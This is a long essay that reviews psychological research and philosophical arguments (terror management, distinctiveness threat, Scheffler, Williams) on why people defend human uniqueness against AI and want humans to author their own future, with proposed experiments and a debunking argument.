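A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that combined a death reminder with attitudes to AI authorship or AI rule. Recent experiments on the threat people see in AI have used other methods. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), for instance, varied how autonomous an AI assistant seemed and measured how threatened people felt and how strongly they supported bans on advanced AI. *When the Source Is Artificial* (Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues, 2026) studied anxiety and threat responses to AI-generated video.

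The missing experiment would randomly assign people to write about one of four subjects: their own death, dental pain, uncertainty about their life, or losing a position that others respected. None of the instructions should mention machines. After a delay, everyone would read the same short account of AI systems that write novels and design city parks, then answer three sets of questions.

One set of questions would measure belief in human uniqueness, for example by asking whether humans have abilities that no machine could ever have. Another would measure preference for human decisions by having participants choose between two park plans, one by residents and one by an AI system, after reading that independent judges had rated them equally good. Without that information, people might choose the residents' plan just because they expected it to be better. The last set would ask how much people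 like or dislike AI. These answers need to stay separate, because someone can enjoy using AI and still want people to plan the park.

The main explanations predict different results:

| Source of the reaction to AI | Belief in human uniqueness | Preference for human decisions | Dislike of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of death, through the wish to be unique | Highest after writing about death | Highest after writing about death | Highest after writing about death |
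| Uncertainty | At least as high after uncertainty as after death, and lower after pain | Same pattern | Same pattern |
| Threatened status | Highest after loss of status | Highest after loss of status | Highest after loss of status |
| Fear of AI as a physical danger | No difference | Highest after death, if people think the AI could do harm | Highest after death, if people think the AI could do harm |
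| Hope that AI will lengthen life | No difference | Lowest after death | Lowest after death |

If all four groups gave the same answers, it could mean that the prompts had no effect or that any unpleasant subject has the same effect. A fifth group that wrote about television would show which explanation is right.

The experiment would have to be large. The failed replications that Treger and colleagues pooled are one reason to plan for a small effect, and Schimmack's estimate of 0.17 standard deviations is a sensible figure. With three outcomes, each test needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. Each group needs about 2(2.39 + 0.84)²/*d*² people, where *d* is the expected difference in standard deviations, 2.39 is the stricter threshold and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a difference of 0.17, this is about 725 per group, or 2,900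 in all. If the researchers had to discard a quarter of the participants, as happened in the 22-laboratory project, they would need to recruit nearly 3,900.

Even that is a minimum, because showing that the effect is specific to death requires the death group to differ from each of the other three groups, and the chance that all three comparisons succeed is below 80%. About 160 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, but a null result with that sample would not rule out the smaller effect. With 725 per group, the margin of error on each comparison is about 0.1 standard deviations, so a difference close to zero would be informative.

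The researchers should also measure people's views of AI some weeks beforehand, in case enthusiasts and sceptics respond in opposite ways. If there are about as many enthusiasts as sceptics, the death and pain groups alone would be large enough to show this.

A second experiment could test whether people think of death when a machine does something they believe only humans can do, which none of the robots in the studies above did. Everyone would read the same good short story, with half believing that a person wrote it and half that an AI system did, and then complete word fragments, some of which could form death-related words. Other fragments should allow words about failure or unemployment, to check whether any change is specific to death. If the AI byline added as many death-related words as an explicit death reminder did in the 22 laboratories, about 440 people per group would probably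 be enough to detect the effect. Aspiring novelists would be good people to recruit because they have the most to lose if AI can write good fiction.

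## Defending what is distinctively human without any thought of death

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed to explain conflict between groups, can account for hostility to clever machines without reference to mortality. It holds that people get part of their identity from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to be clearly different from others and to compare well with them. When another group becomes too much like their own, they feel distinctiveness threat, a discomfort at the blurred boundary, and look for ways to restore the difference. Football fans might feel this without thinking about death if a rival club adopted nearly the same shirt.

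On this account, a machine should threaten people because it does what humans do, whether or not it looks like a corpse or reminds anyone of an animal. Terror management theorists can accept this and add that people who lose their special place also lose some protection from thoughts of death. If people become defensive about AI when nobody has mentioned death, the result fits both theories, but only terror management theory needs the added claim about death to explain it.

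### Robots that look human

One of the first direct tests, published in 2016, used photographs of real robots. Each of 182 people saw a plainly mechanical robot, a humanoid with a roughly human body, or an android built to pass for human. They rated their agreement with four statements about the damage it might do, such as that it seemed "to lessen the value of human existence". On a seven-point scale with four as neutral, androids averaged 3.2, humanoids 2.6 and mechanical robots 2.2, so on average people disagreed with the statements even for androids. The robot's human appearance statistically explained the differences between types, but the amount of mind people saw in it did not.

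In a second study, 51 Italian students, nearly all women, rated how much damage they expected from each of the three kinds of robot and how far each blurred the line between humans and machines. Androids scored 4.5 for blurring, humanoids 2.7 and mechanical robots 1.7, and expected damage followed the same order. But the students saw the three kinds side by side, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

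The four statements about damage also mix two sorts of worry. One is about the value of human existence, but two others are that the robot could easily be used for evil and that it will soon control humans. Someone could agree with those two out of concern for their safety and have no opinion about human identity. The photographs do not rule out death as an explanation either, because one of the androids was Jules, the robot head that prompted so many death-related words in the experiments by Koschate and colleagues.

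Psychologists call threats to jobs, safety and resources realistic threats, as distinct from threats to identity. Another experiment published in 2016 measured both. Participants watched a video of an android or a more mechanical-looking humanoid, and some were told that the robot could outperform humans at various physical and mental tasks. Among those who were told this, the android seemed more threatening than the humanoid and reduced support for robotics research. Among those who heard nothing about the robot's abilities, the android seemed no more threatening than the humanoid, and support for research was, if anything, slightly lower after the humanoid video.

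So looking human was not enough on its own, which is a problem for the simplest version of the distinctiveness account. The capable android raised both kinds of threat, so the result doesn't show which one turned people against the research.

Newer work separates realistic threats from threats to identity a little better. *The impact of anthropomorphism on perceived warmth-competence of AI* (Cui, Qiao and Liu, 2026) reports six studies of people's willingness to cooperate with AI. Reading about or imagining a humanlike AI made it seem warmer and made people more willing to work with it, even under a strong realistic threat. Pictures of humanlike robots had the opposite effect, and its size depended on how much people felt that human distinctiveness was under threat. This suggests that the threat to identity is what reduces cooperation, but the studies tested one threat with words and the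 other with pictures, so the difference in format could also explain the results.

Some people see relations with AI as zero-sum, so that whatever AI gains humans must lose. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a conference abstract covering ten studies, reports that this belief makes AI seem more of a threat to human identity, and that people respond by denying AI's competence and refusing to identify with it. The reaction was stronger when the AI was superior and when the task was one that humans also do, and weaker when the task was dangerous. If fear of death caused the reaction, one might expect danger to strengthen it. The weaker reaction is only a hint that it doesn't, because people also have a practical reason to leave dangerous tasks to machines.

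Uncertainty may also play a part. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort* describes experiments in which a threat from robots increased people's preference for strict social rankings, except when society seemed orderly.

### The changing list of human traits

A group that is losing one comparison can choose another that it still wins. A football club at the bottom of the league may take pride in having the most loyal fans. Social identity theorists call this social creativity. When people compare themselves with machines, it means changing which traits they count as distinctively human.

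Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, studied how people defended human uniqueness after a computer program beat a human champion at the board game Go. The defeat had threatened people's view of humans as rational and refined. People whom the researchers prompted to compare humans with machines were more inclined to describe emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, and as something humans are better at than machines.

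Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, noticed something similar. Conversations about the same program tended to drift towards what AI could not yet do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested this. They listed 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, including using language, using logic, remembering things and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans: having culture, beliefs, a sense of humour, desires, a personality and relationships, being moral, being spiritual, feeling happy and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that respondents saw only a small gap between humans and AI on the first ten and a large one on the rest.

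About 800 people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about what makes trees remarkable, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. In a later experiment, just mentioning that AI was improving had the same effect. Santoro and Monin also tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and concluded that this could not fully explain the results. The five studies had 5,111 participants in all, which makes this "AI effect" much better supported than any link between machines and thoughts of death.

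Santoro and Monin had also expected people who read about AI to downgrade the attributes it shares with humans, but they didn't. These people still thought logic was as essential to being human as the other participants did. They added reasons for thinking humans special without giving up the old ones.

These results are now partly dated. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin point out that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and wonder whether regular users still feel threatened. The list of distinctively human attributes has dated too. Chatbots now make jokes and have recognisable personalities, and some people say they have relationships with them. If the survey were repeated today, several attributes might have to move to the shared list.

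The closest thing to a recent replication comes from China. For *Unity without uniformity*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025) made a new list by asking people which mental capacities humans share with generative AI and which they don't. Drawing attention to generative AI again led people to stress the capacities that set humans apart. The effect was stronger among people with more anthropocentric (human-centred) beliefs. Finding the same shift with a new list and newer systems suggests that the AI effect did not depend on AI being new in 2022.

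People do not value everything that machines lack, however. Gamez-Djokic, Waytz and Kouchaki (2025), in *Poets over quants*, ran nine studies with 2,320 people on the threat that automation and AI pose to careers. People who felt the threat placed more value on creativity. They did not give the same priority to social skills such as collaboration, although Monin had predicted that employers would increasingly look for interpersonal skills. Competition from foreign workers did not make people value creativity more. Gamez-Djokic told PsyPost that people seem to regard creativity as complementary to the new technology. That sounds more like career planning than a defence of humanity, so placing more value on a human trait does not by itself show that identity is at stake.

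De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, examined the extreme case of robots indistinguishable from humans in both appearance and mind. In the first of six experiments, participants saw a photograph of a person, but some were told that it showed an advanced robot. Those participants expected to be less comfortable with the robot than the others did with the person. Later experiments linked this discomfort to the belief that such a robot lacks intangible qualities, such as consciousness, empathy and a soul. They linked that belief, in turn, to the robot's lack of a biological origin. Describing the robots as capable of consciousness made people more comfortable, but people remained concerned about human distinctiveness.

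Even after a machine wins at Go in front of an audience, people can safely defend human uniqueness by pointing to intangible qualities such as a soul, because it is hard to imagine a contest that would prove a machine had one.

In interviews, many people also told De Freitas and colleagues that being a living organism has value in itself. This is awkward for the creatureliness account, because people seem happy to count the body in their favour when they compare themselves with machines. A terror management theorist could reply that people also mentioned the soul, which they expect to outlive the body. But the interviewees had not been reminded of death before they gave either answer. Only two of the six experiments were preregistered.

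The last experiment suggests another motive. When the robots worked in hazardous environments, participants were more likely to deny that the robots could understand being harmed. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to meat-eaters who play down the minds of the animals they eat. People who want to use a robot for unpleasant work have a reason to play down its mind, even if they feel secure about their own place in the world.

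### When agency becomes less essential

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that people insisted less on agency, the capacity to think and act, as a human quality when machines appeared to have it. This result, from three experiments with 920 people in China, suggests that people do not defend every human ability that machines acquire.

In the first study, some of the 240 participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, others read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and the rest read nothing. They then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about high agency, 5.20 among those who read about low agency and 5.01 among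 those who read nothing.

The second experiment was preregistered and had 350 participants. Reading about capable robots again lowered ratings of agency, by about half a standard deviation, and raised agreement that robots blur the line between humans and machines from 4.1 to 5.1 out of 7. It made no difference to ratings of experience, the capacity to feel emotions and desires. Distinctiveness threat statistically accounted for part of the drop in agency ratings, but the evidence for this was weak because the margin of error around the estimate nearly reached zero.

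In the third experiment, the researchers manipulated the threat directly. All 330 participants read about advances in robotics. Half then read that robots' behaviour was enough to show they had agency like ours. The other half read that it was not, because the underlying mechanisms were fundamentally different. The first group rated agency as less essential to humans, but the difference was only about 0.23 standard deviations (p = 0.034).

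Xu and colleagues again interpret this as social creativity, in which people protect human distinctiveness by caring less about what robots can now do. This would matter for the wish for a human-authored future, because setting the course of the future involves planning and deciding. People who defended their special place by caring less about agency might have less reason to object when a machine did the planning.

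However, participants in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* rated whether agency was more essential for humans or for robots, not how essential it is to being human. Someone who has just read that robots are excellent planners could move towards the robot end of the scale because planning now seems important to robots, while still thinking it just as important to humans. The third experiment has the same problem, because its two texts also described robots differently. Santoro and Monin asked about being human without offering robots as the alternative, and they found no downgrading.

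Xu and colleagues explain the disagreement differently. They say that earlier studies used abilities such as computation and detecting sounds, which people had long shared with machines and rated low anyway. That is true of some items, but Santoro and Monin's shared list also included communicating, which was on the list in China as well. Xu and colleagues counted morality as part of agency, where the average rating fell, while Santoro and Monin counted it as distinctively human, where the average rose. Both averages covered several traits, so ratings of morality itself may not have changed. The simplest way to settle the matter would be to repeat the Chinese experiments with Santoro and Monin's question.

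### Art with an AI label

Research on art tests how people react to a machine's work, rather than how they define humanity. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as made by AI. They judged it less creative and so felt less awe. The effect was larger among people who believed that creativity is uniquely human. Millet and colleagues concluded that rating AI art lower protects a worldview that AI has shaken.

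Someone who believes that only humans can be creative will conclude that a machine's picture isn't creative. That conclusion follows from the belief, so they would reach it even if AI didn't worry them. To show that people are defending the belief, an experimenter would have to challenge it first, for instance with evidence that AI systems can be creative, and find that ratings of AI art then fell further.

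There is little doubt that the penalty exists. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports six more experiments, with 2,965 participants, in which people marked down art with an AI label even when they said they could not tell it from human art or believed that a person had helped to make it. Comparing the two kinds of image also made them think more highly of human creativity. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a recent study that found the same bias in creative writing, where it was very difficult to remove. The work is the same under both labels, so better AI would not by itself remove the penalty.

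People may also prefer human art for a reason unrelated to humanity's rank. *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) reports experiments in which people who believed that AI had made an artwork felt less awe and then less empathy for the people in it. If art is partly a way of sharing another person's experience, a picture that no person made offers less, however well it is done. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* makes the related point that viewers who think of AI as an instrument, like a brush or a camera, still credit the work to the person who used it and look for that person's intentions. The lack of a human author can't be the full explanation, because the penalty remained when people believed that a human had collaborated with the AI, unless those viewers saw the AI as a partner rather than a tool.

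### When the boundary gives way

Machines can also make people seem less human. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, start from research showing that people's judgements shift towards a moderate example and away from an extreme one. In an earlier experiment, people rated themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, and less athletic after comparing themselves with the basketball player Michael Jordan.

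Kim and McGill applied this to machines that understand and express emotion. People credit such a machine with something like a human mind, but less of one than a real person has. If they think of the machine and other people as the same kind of thing, their view of people falls towards their view of the machine. In the first of the five main studies, participants who saw robots as more emotionally capable were more willing to support treating employees inconsiderately.

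In the second study, people who saw a robot that danced and seemed to have emotions later described other people as more mechanical or animal-like. But PsyPost reports that the effect reversed when the robot could supposedly also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays, and people seemed more human than before. In a third study, purely cognitive ability did not have the same dehumanising effect as emotional ability.

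People therefore do not always respond to a humanlike machine by insisting that humans are different. They may do so only while the machine still seems to be another kind of thing. This also suggests that emotion may be a risky trait for people to fall back on. Cha and colleagues found that people turned to emotion after machines had outperformed humans at reasoning, but a machine that seems emotional might also weaken the boundary between humans and machines.

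Familiarity with AI may also make people see less of a difference between humans and machines. In *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024. On scales from 0 to 10, the teenagers rated humans 3.8 points above AI for the ability to plan and act on purpose, and 6.0 points above it for the ability to feel. For each extra point on a five-point scale of AI use, the first gap was about 0.6 points smaller and the second about 0.8. Heavier users rated AI higher but did not rate humans lower. The survey can't show whether using AI changed the teenagers' views or whether those who already saw a mind in AI used it more. Its measure of AI use also included unlocking a phone with one's face.

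*LLMorphism* (2026) describes a more radical possibility, that people will come to believe their own minds work like language models and that thinking is just predicting the next word. The paper predicts that people who believe this will see human workers as easier to replace and human expertise as less distinctive. This is a proposal, not yet a finding. If it is right, people would conclude that they had never been so different from the machine, rather than revise the list of human traits to find something it lacks.

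### Religious objections

Belief in human uniqueness has a religious form, in which God made humans in his own image. *God or the Machine? (2026)* reports that people who were more religious had more negative attitudes to AI in two surveys, one of a representative sample of 1,021 people in Chile and one of 411 religious Americans. The second survey included only religious people, so it compares stronger believers with weaker ones, not with atheists.

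The American survey tested three possible links between religion and seeing AI as a threat: moral progressivism, belief that humans are made in God's image, and aversion to "playing God". Only the belief about God's image is directly about human uniqueness, since someone could object just as strongly to playing God with crops or rivers. The paper concludes that social identity and moral attitudes to interfering with nature may both play a part. Fear of death was not among the three links, so the survey neither supports nor rules out a role for it.

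Religious people are not uniformly hostile to AI. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) cites the popularity of religious chatbots as a sign that the same believers can be both wary of AI and open to it. A theory of their behaviour would need to explain this openness as well as their resistance.

### What death would have to add

People defend the boundary between humans and machines, but selectively, and these findings can be explained without thoughts of death. Social identity theory predicted that people would shift to new traits to set humans apart before anyone had looked for this in reactions to AI, and practical interests or a liking for human company can explain much of the rest. But most of these experiments never measured thoughts of death, so they can't show that such thoughts have no effect. To show that they do, terror management theorists need a result that the desire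 for distinctiveness alone would not produce.

The experiment proposed earlier, which compares writing about death with writing about pain, uncertainty or lost status, could test whether death has an effect of its own. Another experiment could combine a death reminder with Santoro and Monin's two articles. If the article about AI raised ratings of distinctively human traits more among people who had written about death than among those who had written about dental pain, the death reminder would be adding to the effect of the threat from AI. This second experiment would need about 970 people for an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of 0.36 standard deviations, and about 4,300 for an extra effect of 0.17.

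The traits people emphasise could separate the two explanations even better. Santoro and Monin's list of distinctively human traits includes several, such as feeling happy and having desires, that most dog owners would also attribute to their dogs. Others, such as having culture and being spiritual, seem to set humans above animals. A distinctiveness threat from AI should raise ratings of both kinds, since machines seem to lack both. If people are trying to escape their mortal bodies, a death reminder should mainly raise ratings of the second kind.

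Researchers could also add "having a living body" and "being mortal" to the list. Both clearly separate humans from machines, so people who only want a sharp boundary should rate them as more essential to being human after reading about AI. People who want to keep death out of mind should instead avoid them, especially after being reminded of death.

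## Believing humans are unique and wanting humans to author their future

Even if thinking about death made people insist that no machine could ever do what humans do, it might not make them want humans to run the world. The first is a belief about what humans and machines are like, and the second is a wish about who should decide. Arguments about AI often confuse these with two other attitudes, the belief that humans are superior and the wish that humanity should continue. Explaining one of the four may not explain the others.

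### Four separate attitudes

A zoologist may think that humans are unique because only they write history, and that bats are unique because no other mammal flies, without ranking either above the other. Someone else may think humans are superior but not unique, because apes and computers also reason, but less well.

A grandmother can hope her family will go on for centuries without having an opinion on whether dolphins have language. She may also be happy for AI systems to govern her great-grandchildren, as long as they govern well. Someone who thinks people should stop having children for the sake of other species does not want humanity to continue, but may still be outraged at the thought of a machine making that decision and sterilising everybody.

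A woman who thinks AI surpasses humans in every faculty, including kindness and moral judgement, can still want humans to choose their own future. She may reason like an adult who turns down a guardian wiser than herself. The guardian would pick a better job and a better husband for her, but she would rather pick them herself, perhaps after asking for advice. Conversely, a man who believes that only humans have souls may want machines to take over because he also believes that only humans commit genocide.

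The comparison with a guardian has a weakness, though, because an adult who refuses a guardian gets to run her own life, but hardly anybody gets to run humanity's. A peasant under an emperor had no more say over the future than he would have had under a machine, yet humans still authored it. A love of self-government explains why people want a say themselves better than it explains why they would prefer an unelected human ruler to an AI system. If people have that preference, it looks more like loyalty to humans as a group.

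### From the belief to the wish

The two-essay experiments measured belief in human uniqueness, perhaps mixed with belief in human superiority. Santoro and Monin asked which traits are essential to being human. None of these researchers asked who should decide humanity's future.

Their results don't explain the wish for human authorship without a further premise. The most plausible is that people want humans to decide because they think good decisions require something only humans have. This is probably true of many people. Someone who thinks machines have no moral sense, for example, has an excellent reason to keep them from sentencing criminals. But if this were the only reason, the wish should fade as people come to believe that AI has a moral sense, and the woman in the example shows that it need not.

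Researchers could test the premise by convincing some participants that AI has a capacity thought to be uniquely human, then seeing whether their preference for human decisions falls. Xu and colleagues did the first half when they told people about capable robots, but they did not ask whether such robots should be in charge.

Even if the premise holds, a death reminder would have little effect on the preference for human decisions. On average, a death reminder raised ratings of the uniqueness essay by about 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose a one-standard-deviation rise in belief in uniqueness raises the preference for human decisions by 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly strong link. The death reminder would then raise that preference by only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 4,400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

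Fear of death might more directly affect people's wish for humans to author their future, without changing their beliefs about human uniqueness. Before considering that, it helps to know why people who think humans are nothing special might still care about the human future.

### Scheffler and the people who come after us

In his lectures *The Afterlife*, later expanded into the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Scheffler (2012) asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death. Scheffler thinks few of us would be indifferent to this just because we would not be alive to see it.

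He also thinks that much of what people do would stop seeming worthwhile. A cure for cancer may take decades to find, and its value lies in helping many people over a long time, so a researcher who knew about the asteroid might well give up. The same goes for making buildings safer in earthquakes, reforming institutions or keeping a tradition alive. Yet researchers know that they themselves will die, and they still work happily on cures they don't expect to see.

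The asteroid would also kill everyone's friends and children, and that alone could explain the dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. No one in this story has to die early, and the only people missing are strangers who will never exist. He finds it plausible that such a world would suffer from "widespread apathy, anomie, and despair", and that even books, music and food would lose some of their appeal. If so, the existence of future strangers in one respect matters more to people than their own survival, because they can go on valuing things when they know they will die, but not when they expect no one to come after them.

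As Scheffler says, this is a conjecture about how people would react, not a finding. It does not require humans to be unique, since curing cancer patients is worthwhile whether or not a machine can write a good sonnet.

Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of the book, raises an objection based on the certainty that humanity will end. If people can live valuable lives only when other valuable lives come later, then the last generation's lives have no value, so their parents' lives have none either, and so on back to the first humans. The review compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which can pay its investors only as long as new ones keep joining. It concludes that eating, making love, raising children and listening to music must be good whatever happens later. In her comments on the lectures, the philosopher Susan Wolf similarly argues that people facing extinction ought to "snap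 out of it" after a while and go on creating beauty and helping each other, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*.

The best reply is that the regress depends on a life without successors having no value at all, which is more than Scheffler claims. He says relief from severe pain would still matter in a childless world and friendship probably would too, but he is unsure about scholarship. If the last generation keeps some of these goods, the regress never starts. Wolf's advice is good for a musician but not much use to a cancer researcher, whose work depends on having patients.

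Scheffler's argument mainly supports wanting humanity to continue. It gives at most indirect support to wanting humans to decide their own future, because a cure works just as well on people who live under AI management.

### Williams and the helpful aliens

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, comes closer to that wish. He argues that humans have no importance to the universe, but that this doesn't make them unimportant. He thinks there is no cosmic test of significance, so people who feel tiny beside the galaxies are wrong to assume that humans have failed one. People who put humans first need only mean that humans matter more to them.

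Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams answers that racists could not defend themselves by citing race alone, so they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they oppressed. In his view, the fact that someone is human is enough reason to help them, without any further claim about what they are like. We send the fire brigade to people in a burning building without first asking how intelligent they are.

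He then imagines the arrival of aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist, perhaps under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would appeal to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea that people already use whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. He ends by asking readers which side they are on.

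The resisters cannot be claiming that humans govern better, because in the story humans don't. They are in the same position as the woman who thinks AI is better than us at everything and still wants humans to choose.

In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer. Savulescu argues, among other things, that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary it is to care about species membership. This is a serious worry, because a white supremacist can also ask which side you are on, and if loyalty needs no further reasons, it is hard to see how Williams could answer him.

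One answer is that the resisters' loyalty to humans is a refusal to let the aliens rule and remake them, not a plan to rule the aliens. A small, badly run country can likewise refuse to join a well-run neighbour without thinking its own people superior. Williams also says that if creatures arrived who could argue with us, anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them would have badly underestimated the problem. Loyalty to humans would therefore not excuse mistreating an AI system that had interests of its own. But this answer defends only humans' wish to govern themselves, and doesn't settle who should decide matters that affect both humans and such a system.

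### Children, legacies and reminders of death

A terror management theorist can accept everything Scheffler and Williams say about what matters to people, and add that people care about humanity's future partly because it offers them symbolic immortality. If this is right, reminders of death should make people care more about what comes after them.

Wisman and Goldenberg, in *From the Grave to the Cradle* (2005), tested this by measuring people's desire for children. In their first study, 76 students in Amsterdam wrote about either death or watching television and, after a delay, said how many children they would like "in your fantasy" and "in reality". The researchers averaged the two answers. Men wanted 2.78 children after writing about death, compared with 2.00 after writing about television. Women wanted slightly fewer after writing about death (2.30, compared with 2.53), but that difference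 could easily be chance.

In the second study, participants wrote about either death or a visit to the dentist. Men wanted 2.87 children in the death group and 2.13 in the dentist group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Women again showed no increase. Everyone then rated an essay praising the Netherlands. Women liked it more if they had written about death, but men did not. Wisman and Goldenberg infer that wishing for more children had already protected the men, so they didn't need to defend their country.

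They suspected that the women saw children as a threat to their careers, another source of self-esteem. In a later study, the researchers drew women's attention to ways of combining children with a career, and a death reminder then raised the number of children these women wanted as well.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. The first two studies had only about 20 people in each group. The difference among men in the first study was about 0.9 standard deviations, far above the corrected estimates for death reminders in general. Wanting more children also may not mean that a man cares about humanity's long-term survival.

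Research on legacies is closer to that interest. People usually give less to those who will benefit in the future than to those who will benefit now, but in the experiments in *It's Only a Matter of Time*, thinking about death reversed this tendency. Wade-Benzoni (2006), in *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future*, had predicted that death reminders would make people more generous to future generations than to needy people alive today. This prediction is useful because both groups should benefit if thinking about death simply made people kinder. The Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*, adds that people were keener to help if they felt connected to the beneficiaries, and quotes Wade-Benzoni as saying that acting for future generations can be "a dramatic form of self-interest".

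In a thesis at the University of Alberta, Andy Scott asked Americans how long they expected the United States to last. Reminding them of death raised the estimates of those who identified strongly with the country, but only if they had little belief in literal immortality. Although expecting a country to last is different from wanting it to, the result fits Scheffler's suggestion that people may need to believe in either a life after death or a future for humanity for their present lives to still have a point.

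### Whether the two accounts compete

The philosophical argument closest to the terror management reading is Altshuler's in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*. Altshuler thinks Scheffler's comparison between one's own death and humanity's is unfair, because people have always known they will die and have chosen their projects accordingly. A fair comparison would involve immortals who suddenly learned they were going to die. If one of them had planned to record the death of every star, that project would collapse too.

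Altshuler then argues that caring about humanity's future is a way of caring about one's own survival. People want to leave traces that express who they were, and a trace can do that only if somebody responds to it. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that death breaks the most direct links between a person's present experiences and future ones, but leaves others, such as other people's memories of the person and thoughts the person influenced. On that view, anyone whose influence continues has partly survived. Altshuler adds that this view may move people even if it is bad metaphysics, and that they may have other reasons to care about the future.

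Scheffler comes close to this view himself. He says that having friends who will outlive us makes the future feel like a party we had to leave early, and he describes human extinction as the final defeat of our strategies for "mastering time and its terrors". He identifies what depends on the human future, and terror management theorists offer an explanation of largely the same dependence. Whether their explanation would discredit our attachment to that future is a separate question.

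The two accounts seem to conflict over false comfort. Scheffler imagines a powerful being who offers people in a doomed world either a real future for humanity or a drug that would make them falsely believe in one. He expects them to think the drug a poor substitute. Terror management theory might seem to imply that either would do, since a false belief should reduce anxiety as well as a true one. But a belief like this comforts people only while they think it is true, so they need not want a comfort they know to be fake.

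A better test is to imagine a cancer researcher who knows she will never die, and so has no use for symbolic immortality. If every possible patient were about to disappear, her work would still become as pointless as anyone else's, and fear of death would play no part in that. Fear of death is a more plausible explanation for the stranger part of Scheffler's conjecture, that a novel or a good dinner would seem hollow in a world without children, even though the reader and the diner have lost nothing they were aiming at.

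### Survivors or authors

None of this explains why people would want future humans to be in charge. That depends on how people hope to live on after death. If they hope to live on through their genes, it is enough that humans survive, under any government. If they hope to be remembered, someone has to remember them, but Altshuler allows that this audience might not have to be human. For example, a machine could read a novelist's books after her death, and could read them more attentively than her grandchildren do.

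Peraza and Soenke, in a conference abstract, ask whether children still offer their parents a kind of immortality if they don't share their parents' view of the world. If such children don't, then human survivors are not enough, and the parents' values must survive too. This hardly helps the case for humans authoring their future, because people who are free to do so may reject everything their grandparents valued, whereas an AI system built to preserve those values might keep them going indefinitely. Someone who mainly wants to outlast death could have good reason to prefer the AI system.

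The review in Boston Review also argues that survival alone is not enough. Knowing that humans will live on as docile food for aliens would be no comfort, so the future has to contain lives worth living. But people under kindly AI management could still fall in love, play music and bring up children.

The strongest link to authorship is through traditions. Scheffler describes people who take part in a tradition as custodians of values they will hand on. Some traditions, such as law, science and democracy, consist largely of making decisions. A judge who hopes that something of hers will live on in the law needs later judges to interpret and revise it. If AI systems did all the interpreting, she might feel that the line of custodians had ended with her, even if the AI systems' judgments were excellent. A fear of death could well support the wish for a human-authored future in someone like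 her, but not in the grandmother who only wants descendants.

An experiment could separate these cases by asking people to choose between two futures. In one, humans live comfortably under AI management for a million years. In the other, they govern themselves but last only a hundred thousand years. If people mainly want humans to survive, a death reminder should push them towards the longer, managed future. It should push them towards the self-governed future only if they feel that a future humans did not choose would no longer be theirs.

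## Whether an origin in death anxiety would discredit the value

The replication record gives little reason to believe that death anxiety is why people want humans to decide their own future. The claim is still worth accepting for the sake of argument, because many people would think it discredits that value. Learning that you want something only because you are afraid of dying sounds like a reason to stop wanting it.

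### The argument, premise by premise

An argument of this kind is a debunking argument. It concludes that a belief or value loses support because what caused it does not track whether it is correct. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form. A causal premise names what explains the belief, and an epistemic premise adds that this cause is "off track", meaning that it does not lead people towards the truth. Kahane also discusses what happens when a belief has other support, which is easier to test as a separate premise. Applied to the human-authored future, the argument runs:

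1. People believe that humans should author their own future because they are anxious about their own deaths.
2. Anxiety about death does not track whether humans should author their own future.
3. The belief has no independent support.
4. Therefore, people are not justified in believing that humans should author their own future.

The premises are about a belief because a mere wish, such as a craving for salt, is neither justified nor unjustified. But people who want a human-authored future usually also believe that it is worth wanting, and the argument is an objection to that belief.

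Even if every premise is true, the argument could show at most that people have no good reason to favour human authorship, not that AI systems should take over. Similarly, a man who realises that he only dreamed his train leaves at nine has not learned that it leaves at ten. Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative" for this reason.

### When origins matter

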